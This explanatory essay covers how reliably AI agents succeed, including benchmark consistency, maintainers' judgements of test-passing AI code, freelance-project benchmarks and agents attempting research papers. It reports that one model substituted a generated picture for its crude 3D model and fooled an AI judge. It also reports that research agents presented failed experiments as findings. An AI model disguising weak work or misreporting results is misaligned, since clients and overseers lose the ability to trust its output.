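Suppose two models both average 60 percent on 100 questions. The steady model answers the same 60 questions correctly however they are worded, while the erratic model has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly in any given wording. If a user tries five wordings of each question and can recognise a right answer, the steady model still solves 60 questions and the erratic one solves about 99. If all five answers have to be right, the steady model scores 60 and the erratic one about 8. A user who picks out the right answer is supervising the model, so the choice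 between the two depends on whether the model will be supervised.

Models with similar average scores can rank differently depending on how reliably they must succeed. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average scores were within 2 points of each other. In about half of these pairs, one model did better when one success in five attempts was enough, and the other did better when all five attempts had to succeed. On a test of general knowledge, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 had almost identical averages, but the older version scored 10 points higher when all five attempts had to succeed and 9 points lower when one success was enough.

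Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't reveal all of this variation. On one benchmark, two answers from a small Qwen model differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time when the prompt wording was the same and 17.2 percent of the time when it was different. Most of the models in the study were fairly small, so the effect may be a different size in the largest ones.

### Each further nine

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving software team, argues that each further "nine" of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. Going from 90 to 99 percent removes 90 failures per thousand attempts, while the same effort to go from 99 to 99.9 percent removes only 9. This would be true if each round of work removed a fixed share of the remaining failures, and it would explain why an impressive demonstration can come many years before a product that works without supervision.

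Ord's half-life model gives a similar pattern in time. Each further nine of reliability divides the length of task an agent can do by about ten. When he wrote, horizons in METR's data were doubling every 7 months, and at that rate an agent needs about two years to get back to the original length. With a doubling time of 4 months, it would need about 13 months. Ord's and Karpathy's versions are both rules of thumb. Karpathy's comes from driving, where the failures that matter are extremely rare and a crash can't be undone.

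The best reply is that agents can often check and correct their own output. If an agent gets 1 percent of its steps wrong but finds and repairs nine in ten of those errors before they do any harm, only 0.1 percent of its steps stay wrong. Its chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37 to 90 percent, even though the underlying model is no better.

Working without supervision depends on the agent noticing and repairing its own errors. An agent that has misread an instruction will probably check its work against the same misreading, so ten of its checks won't be as reliable as ten independent ones. An outside check, such as a program's test suite, doesn't depend on how the agent read the instruction, but it can still miss errors.

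### Code that passes its tests

Maintainers decide which changes go into a shared program, and they would have to keep working with any agent's code they accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports how four maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes that attempted to solve problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench. METR counted any change that failed the automated tests as a rejection.

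The maintainers weren't told which changes came from AI. As a control, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore scored the models relative to that 68 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have accepted only about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were clumsy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem, despite passing every test.

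A maintainer who rejects a bad change loses some time. If an agent merges its own changes, the bad ones go into the program, and the tests won't catch them because the changes have already passed.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the complaints about style. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written for one fix can reject other valid fixes, though METR found this for only 1 of 27 problems in its own small check.

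### Freelance projects and office work

Programming has automated tests that many other fields lack. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and audio production. People compare each result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a client would accept it. At first, the best agents produced acceptable work on less than 3 percent of the projects.

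In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that a client would accept 15.8 percent of Claude Fable 5's projects, 8.3 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's and 6.3 percent of GPT-5.5's. The top score had risen sixfold in under a year, though the newer models also had better supporting software. But a client would still turn down about five in six of the best agent's projects.

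The new software included a second agent as a critic. It opened the files, compared them with the client's brief and sent them back for revision until it accepted them or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results, which supports the argument that agents can correct their work.

But an attempt to replace the human judges with an AI judge went badly. The developers adjusted the AI judge to match people's verdicts on older models, then tried it on newer ones. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. For one floor plan project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its crude 3D model. A judge can catch this by opening the 3D file, but agents are still poor at using that kind of software. An AI supervisor with the same weakness as the worker would miss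 these errors.

The results also show that a time horizon measured on software tasks predicts little about other work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). METR estimated an earlier Anthropic model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. If that horizon applied here, agents should complete over half the projects. But success on these projects doesn't fall as they get longer. The Center for AI Safety found that agents finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

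Even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a freelancer's job. Brand and Burnham argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the projects are too well defined and self-contained to show this. Somebody has already found the client, agreed on what they want and collected the files.

Epoch AI tested models on something closer to an ordinary job by giving them its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the marking criteria on average. A report can meet most criteria and still be unfit to publish because it contains a wrong number, so this score doesn't show how much of the work was ready to use. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)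 found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the company's index of general capability.

### Two research papers

Research is even harder to check, because there may be no finished example to compare it with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

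The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced their results. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were much like the authors' own. But the agents tested them on small or artificial data sets, gave up when the tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The author who gave the score of 1 complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded too quickly that no useful signal existed.

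Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and rarely rethought the experiments, even though they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had been told about the faults and had the resources to fix them, but they lacked the judgement to see which faults mattered and to start again.

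This is a small study. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which might have made them harsher. Newer models may do better, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The agents also had some help from the researchers, who fixed a software bug, gave them an extra day and asked them to make the writing clearer.

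### Eleven days with Bun

Agents have also finished some very large jobs. Working under one engineer, they ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Rewriting a large program in a new language can take a team many months.

Porting a program suits agents unusually well. The old program defines what the new one should do, so nobody has to decide whether the goal is worthwhile or when the answer is good enough. Agents can run both versions on the same input and compare the outputs to see where to look for errors. These checks let them make thousands of mistakes and still finish with a working program. Kirgis and colleagues list similar successes in AI research, where agents have beaten experts at tasks with a score to improve, such as training a small language model faster.

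An engineer still directed the port. It is good evidence that one person can now direct an enormous amount of programming, which matters a great deal to a software company, but it doesn't show how the agents would have done alone. Matching outputs also can't reveal faults in situations that nobody tested. Those faults appear later, when people use the program for their own work.
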